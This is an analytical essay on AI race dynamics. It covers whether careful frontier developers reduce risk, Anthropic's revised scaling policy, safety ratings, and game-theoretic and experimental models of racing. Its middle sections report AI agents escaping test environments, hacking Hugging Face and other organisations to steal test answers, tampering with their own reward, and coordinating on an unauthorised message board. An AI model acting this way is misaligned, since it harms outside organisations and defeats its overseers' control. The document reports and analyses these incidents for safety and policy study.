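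Nobody outside a secret project could say how far behind it was. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, so the absence of known projects is only mildly reassuring. The quickest way to catch up would be to steal a leading model's weights. A state that did so would have no lag on the day of the theft, but it would need its own researchers and chips to go further. Some analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any country's lead short-lived. If so, a careful developer with poor security may unknowingly be building AI for an actor determined to steal it.

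### Small groups

Small groups are the most varied potential builders. Some want prestige, and some believe that superintelligence would cure diseases or end poverty and that the risk is small. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, expect some such developers to gamble on superintelligence because the potential benefits are so large.

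When many groups decide independently whether to risk building superintelligence, even a small chance that each will do so adds up. If 72 groups each have a 3% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁷², or about 89%. Researchers call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious group decides for everyone. But a group also needs the resources to build superintelligence, and if only five of the 72 have them, the chance falls to about 14%. The high cost of frontier AI therefore makes it much less likely that a reckless group will build it.

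This protection weakens over time. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Epoch AI's data show a similar trend in the computation needed for training. In August 2025, less than two and a half years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored well above the original GPT-4 but took less than a quarter as much computation to train. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

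A small group starting from scratch is probably years behind the frontier. If it downloads an open-weight model, it starts only a few months behind and can cheaply retrain the model for its own purposes, but it still cannot afford the large training runs needed to overtake the leaders. For now, the danger that small groups will misuse existing models is greater than the danger that they will build superintelligence first. But they are also the best reason to believe that someone will eventually build it, because no company's restraint, and perhaps no government treaty, can keep the cost of building it high forever.

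### Followers depend on the leaders

The lag would be longer if leading developers did not help their followers. Sometimes a leader helps just by showing that something is possible. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. On 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1's release, OpenAI released o1-preview and showed that training a model to reason at length before answering worked very well. As scaling01 notes, catching up is easier than going first, because the leader has already shown which direction is worth taking.

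Followers also learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such efforts to Chinese developers, according to scaling01, although outsiders don't know how much they helped. Leading models also write code and run experiments for anyone who pays to use them. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its competitors can use similar tools.

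This dependence could make stopping more effective than the lag alone implies. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to reach a dangerous capability and the rival needs 26. If a third of the rival's speed comes from following the leader, the rival would need 39 months without that help, so stopping would delay the danger by 15 months instead of two. These numbers are only an illustration, and they favor stopping, because the rival could keep learning from existing models. The rival could also follow another leader if only one company stopped, so the effect would be largest if all the leading American companies slowed down together.

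tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the lag would become if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. Nobody has a good estimate of how large each share is. The two authors would concentrate on distillation, which they think may contribute a great deal and is comparatively easy to reduce.

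A careful company can make its work somewhat harder to copy without stopping development. It can guard its weights, block users who are copying its models, and publish less about how it trains them. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the company is being careful, and the company funds its research by selling access to the models its followers learn from.

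## Does a careful developer make the outcome safer?

Careful developers have probably made the industry somewhat safer, mainly by publishing safety rules and methods that competitors copied. It is less clear that they have made the outcome safer overall, because they have also sped up the field. In 2026, even the company with the best safety ratings found that its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

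Amodei claims that a careful company at the frontier lowers the risk from all AI, including AI built by others. It could do this through research that requires frontier models, methods that rivals copy, recruits and customers who reward good practice, credibility with governments, or AI that defends against other AI. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Research on the newest models

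If this part of the claim is right, a careful developer should learn things from its newest models that nobody could have learned from older ones, and use what it learns to make later models safer. Amodei thinks this has only recently become possible. He writes that models in 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, and that slowing down to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That supports Anthropic's original reason for working at the frontier, but it also suggests that Anthropic learned rather little from the models it built in its first few years about the problems that worry him most.

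Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. Some environments are faulty and let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model that the company deliberately trained on 80 faulty environments from its real work. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

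Any developer can use this finding, though a group without a frontier model could hardly have produced it. Researchers need access to such a model, but they don't need to build one. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. A government could require more access like this without anyone founding another frontier company.

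### Rules that competitors copy

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first, and that some companies had built filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

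The spread of responsible scaling policies is the clearest success of the race to the top, though Anthropic shares the credit. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed and pitched the idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. Without Anthropic, METR might have found another company willing to adopt such a policy first. Many companies also made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so governments probably helped spread the practice.

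Karnofsky also thinks the policy changed Anthropic itself. Filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes they would have been weaker without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

### How independent reviewers rate the companies

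The number of companies with a framework is little evidence of how good the frameworks are. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven researchers and governance experts each graded every area against an absolute standard, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

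| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

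These grades give some support to the idea that it matters who leads, because the gap between Anthropic and the companies at the bottom is large. But OpenAI and Google, the companies most likely to take over if Anthropic stopped, are not far behind it. On existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+. Panel members called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that methods for spotting misbehaviour would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

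The panel found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published full frameworks. The race to the top has so far worked best on companies that already had some interest in appearing responsible.

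The index has limitations. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The institute also campaigns on these questions. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the last four places, perhaps because careless companies ignore surveys or because not answering lowers a company's score.

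### Recruits and customers

Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of some responsible practice. He asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. If this works as he describes, it would be a powerful way to influence other companies. To check it, an outsider would need to know which practices he means, which companies adopted them and when, but Amodei gives only the general pattern.

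Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but sees how it could give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about, since someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. Recruits can also judge a company's reputation more easily than its conduct, at least until they work there.

Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate requests, and that staff have to deal with complaints and with customers who want exemptions. In the largest known case, the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, and that a customer can punish a company for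 doing so.

### Credibility with governments

Anthropic hoped that its policy would help governments see when AI had become dangerous. When a model reached one of the policy's thresholds, the company planned to adopt stricter safeguards and use the evidence to persuade others to act. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic admits that this mostly did not happen. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to appear before such a trial ends.

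Anyone who wants to build dangerous systems partly to warn people about them faces a serious problem, because the warning may be easy to ignore until something goes wrong. Anthropic influenced the state and European laws on safety frameworks, but in February 2026 it judged that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Williams and Freund think the company has done less to get stronger rules than its own reasoning calls for. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

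### AI as a defence

Computer security has provided the best test so far of Amodei's hope that well-built AI will help with defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

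A company that learns of a flaw before attackers do can repair it. A careful leader therefore helps if defenders repair enough flaws before someone less careful has a similar model. For hacking, similar models have recently followed after four to seven months. The number of flaws found is impressive, but the number repaired in that time would be better evidence. A head start also depends on preventing unauthorized access to the model. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), within days of the model's limited release Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached it through a contractor.

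Success in computer security might not carry over to other dangers. A software company can release a fix in a day, but protecting people from an engineered germ takes much longer.

### The promise to pause alone

A careful leader is most obviously useful if it will stop when it cannot make a model safe. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards had fallen behind its models' capabilities. The policy always had an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

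On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

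The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as necessary to make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. It would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

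The first of these is a promise to give up a lead, but American companies have recently been within about two months of each other, so Anthropic may never have to keep it. The second requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. Anthropic says it already has several close competitors, some of them less careful, and neither covers that situation.

Anthropic mainly justifies the change with its familiar argument that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It says it would also lose its ability to do safety research, but acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

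Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that if crossing a threshold would force a company to pause for years, its staff have an incentive to decide that they haven't crossed it. He also thinks that a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, although he can imagine cases where pausing would be the best way to warn people.

The critics mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable. They object to Anthropic having made it and benefited from it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that this will make future agreements harder, though he credits the company for saying so in advance. Karnofsky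 replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. But they think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that others would use the revision as an excuse. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone. That finding does not show that the other three were following Anthropic. Still, competitors that copy a leader's good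 practices can also copy its retreats. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that no government had a durable replacement for these pledges ready.

The revision makes careful leadership less valuable than it seemed in 2023, because Anthropic's restraint now depends more openly on its competitors. Anthropic can still slow down to some extent. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It still released a leading model, Claude Fable 5, in June. So a company at the frontier can take weeks for extra care without losing its place, even if it cannot take years.

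### The incidents of summer 2026

The attack that alarmed Amodei became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had the second-highest score in the safety index, and the panel had ranked it first for risk assessment weeks before.

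The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. These incidents were smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic partly blamed the faulty setup, but it also said that the models had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow goal and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

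Anthropic had known about both tendencies and had worked hard to address a likely cause. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. But it had been creating environments faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that its precautions prevented worse incidents, but that gaps in them contributed to the incidents that occurred. The experiment with the 80 faulty environments makes this plausible, although Anthropic ran it on its own models.

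The incidents suggest that care helps but that no developer is careful enough yet. In each case that Anthropic reported, the developer wanted a safe result but didn't get it. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models learn from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's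 *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is stronger evidence than the resignation because he knows the safety work well and had good reason to defend it. Hubinger still stayed at Anthropic. A person can agree with Coxon about the danger and still think that leaving would put the work in worse hands.

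Coxon's career also shows how a careful company can make building advanced AI respectable. Someone who would refuse to work for an openly reckless developer may join a careful one and help make its models more capable. Habryka thinks the old RSP gave senior employees "social license to work at Anthropic". Another critic, Ruben Bloom, remembers employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and later telling him that the RSP would keep it safe. Coxon probably reached more people by leaving Anthropic than he could have if he had never worked there.

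### Is it worth being in front?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic makes other developers hurry towards superintelligence by competing to build the best models, but also makes them more careful by competing on safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". If even the most careful developer isn't safe, the added care may not make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

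He also points out that a company can influence others without being first. Amodei agrees, but says that a follower has less influence than a leader. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

A careful company might do more good as a follower, even if leading would give it more influence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the company. If it leads, its example cuts that risk by a quarter, but it also speeds up the field, which raises the risk by 30%. The risk is then 20% × 0.75 × 1.30, or 19.5%, which is barely an improvement. If it follows, it cuts the risk by only 15% but raises it by only 5%, which leaves about 17.9%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and different guesses would favour the leader. A follower would also have less money for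 research and less capable models to study. But Amodei's case for leading depends on the leader's extra influence outweighing the risk it adds by speeding up the field more.

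## How does competition affect safety?

In most mathematical models of an AI race, competition makes developers less careful. The danger is greatest when rivals are close together and each would hate to see the other win. But in some of the same models, a careful developer has good reason to race against a reckless one. Researchers who use these models disagree about whether it helps for rivals to know who is ahead, and about when regulation does more good than harm.

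### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

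Every team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s minus the lead. It compares two options:

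- If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the follower can expect s × (1 − e).
- If it cuts its precautions just enough to win, it can expect slightly less than s minus the lead.

The follower does better by overtaking if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s being greater than lead ÷ e. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than lead ÷ e, up to the maximum of 1, because the follower would otherwise reduce its own safety and win.

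With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To win, the follower would then have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, but it already has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it loses, so it has nothing to gain. These results match Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

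Both teams in this example understand the danger and consider a disaster the worst possible outcome, but they can still end up with a 70% chance of one. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity limits the leader in this derivation. So a careful leader's goodwill doesn't give it more time unless the follower would be fairly content to see it win.

Now suppose the follower ignores the danger and takes no precautions. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety just below 0.3, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If the leader drops out, disaster is certain. This is the simplest form of the build-first argument. It is correct on these assumptions, but it requires that the leader is already ahead and that nobody can stop the follower.

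But a new careful company can make things worse. If it enters the race 0.1 ahead of the old leader, the gap between first and second place shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and at full enmity the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. If it enters just behind the leader, it adds no pressure as long as it would be happy for the leader to win safely. So the model gives some support to having a careful company that stays behind the frontier, though that company would need to be willing to lose.

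### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when teams' capabilities vary at random between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With a maximum of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
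| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk because the race is likely to be closer. Knowing about capabilities also tends to increase it, because teams cut their precautions when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is just behind them. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

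The result about information counts against asking developers to disclose their progress or admit inspectors, but it depends on the team with the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They found that a race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the harm done when others discover that they are close. They also cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

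The leading American AI companies already publish test scores and are often within about two months of each other, so more openness between them might mostly confirm that the race is close. Openness between countries could be more useful if each exaggerates how hard the other is trying.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. They found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions affect the risk, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. This version is closer to the situation of AI companies, since a company that comes second can still release a dangerous model.

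### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, as more companies join the race, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a certain number of companies, AGI has a negative expected value for the companies themselves, but they still race to build it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they might as well take part and hope to win.

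This helps explain how company leaders can warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to build it. They may be sincere, and they may also prefer a race in which a rule slows their competitors too. It also means that a company's willingness to build is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking, even for the company.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different mathematical method and reaches a similar result, which it calls the "suicide region". It suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether a misaligned system will cause extinction or a survivable accident. Having to pay for survivable accidents could therefore discourage developers from risking either. This seems reasonable as long as developers expect survivable accidents to be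 much more likely than extinction, and expect courts to make them pay.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI but don't always make it safer. In a crowded race, where AGI is no longer worth the risk for the companies, limits reduce the chance of a catastrophe. With few companies, limits can increase that chance, because a company with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. So a government that restricts computing power might do better if it also reduces the number of competitors.

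The model also supports a version of careful leadership. If one company credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could also lead private companies to slow down, which makes this one of the few models in which an additional developer can reduce the risk. A private company that needs to sell its models to pay for research is under more pressure than such a project.

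### When regulation helps and when it harms

Real companies make many decisions over the years, and they earn money before anyone wins the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race over many rounds. Developers who take precautions pay for them each round and move at normal speed. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which they skip them. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

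Suppose the race is short and the final prize is so large that earlier earnings hardly matter. Two developers who are both safe or both unsafe share the prize, but unsafe developers get it sooner and keep it only if they avoid a setback. The two pairs do equally well when speed × (1 − risk) equals 1, where speed is how fast unsafe developers are relative to safe ones. So if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, both developers are better off being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

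An unsafe developer who faces a safe one wins the whole prize, though, and this temptation makes unsafe behaviour spread at much higher risks. Han and colleagues found that safe behaviour becomes the norm only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed), or 78% in this example. What regulation achieves depends on the risk:

- Below 33%, enforcing safety makes the developers worse off, because the extra speed is worth the risk to them.
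- Between 33% and 78%, all of them would do better if everyone were safe, but competition makes them unsafe, so regulation helps.
- Above 78%, most developers choose safety anyway, so regulation changes little.

As the number of competitors grows, the middle range of risk expands until no risk is high enough to make developers choose safety without regulation. In a very long race, what developers earn along the way matters more than the prize for finishing first, and they are often more cautious than would be best for them. Han and colleagues concluded that in such races, governments should encourage some risk-taking by monitoring developers less.

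These results should not reassure anyone worried about extinction, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the competitors earn on average. They found much the same pattern in short races when competitors share the damage from a setback, but the public is not in the race and has no share of the winnings. It may be worth accepting a 30% risk of a failed product for 50% more speed, but not a 30% risk of killing everyone. The finding that regulation can backfire is therefore more useful for ordinary products than for superintelligence.

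In the original model, every developer also competes with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) tested networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its members. This fits Anthropic's hope that a prominent company can raise standards elsewhere. But developers in the model copy successful competitors, so a prominent company's caution spreads only if it also does well.

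### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as these models predict. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, so nobody knew when the race would finish. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or both players shared it if they tied.

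Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%. The researchers added the 10% group later. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

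The payoffs may explain part of the first result, because a little unsafe play was very profitable at every level of risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even in the 90% group.

The clearest other pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

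The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with a lead. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should test them before any government relies on them. The response to an opponent's last move is the most believable pattern because people behave similarly in many other repeated games.

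The experiment also differs from an AI catastrophe because the risk was private. Players who took no risks could lose the race, but their opponent's recklessness could not wipe out their earnings. In a shared catastrophe, careful people would be harmed too. This could make people more willing to race, since they are in danger anyway, or more willing to agree on restraint. We can't tell which from this experiment. It also kept the level of competition the same in every group, so it did not test whether more competition makes people less careful.

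### The case against racing China

The United States faces many of the same choices as a team in these models, with China as its main rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing would be against a country's interests even if it expected to win. The paper sets out four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

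On these assumptions, the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The two philosophers start with payoffs of this kind and then revise them. They reduce the value of a race between both sides because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone because it might not bring a decisive advantage. One side's payoffs are then:

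| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

The paper uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Under the revised payoffs, racing is better than holding back if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so the table alone doesn't show that anyone should hold back.

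The argument depends much more on their claim that one country can influence whether the other races. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Taking the numbers literally, racing is then worth 1 to the United States. Holding back is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that China also holds back, so it is better if that chance is more than one in three. A chance that high is fairly plausible, because the public evidence that China is trying to win such a race is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race whatever happens. They also accept that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

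Some of their reasons for expecting a race to go badly apply even if AI is aligned. A faster race could also lead to misuse, a preventive war, successive disruptions that societies cannot absorb, or people gradually handing power to AI systems because their competitors do. Better alignment techniques would not solve these problems without changes to laws, agreements and institutions, which cannot change as fast as AI research advances.

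Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests that reveal a dangerous model achieve little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent that has today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. A long lead is hard to keep because a rival can steal models or sabotage the leader's work. On a widely used five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while protection from the most capable states requires level 5. AI that improves itself very quickly might produce a long lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI would not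 gain an advantage from it.

The same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall apply the argument to the United States and China. They describe three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. If a government feared that a rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. But Rendall and colleagues admit that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

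*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It identifies how much worse a catastrophe would have to be than losing safely to the other state before pausing serves each state's own interest. People who support a race often treat defeat as almost as bad as destruction. If they are right, even a large risk of extinction may not be enough to make a state stop.

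### The case for keeping a lead

The strongest case for staying ahead starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that a healthy American lead would provide "room to maneuver". He said the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment during the most dangerous period, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He thought it very important that the lead be one or two years rather than a month or two, because only the longer lead would leave a reasonable margin for safety. He had little hope of avoiding the race altogether. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which disputes the usual justification for racing, quotes him as saying that a safety treaty "seems fanciful to me".

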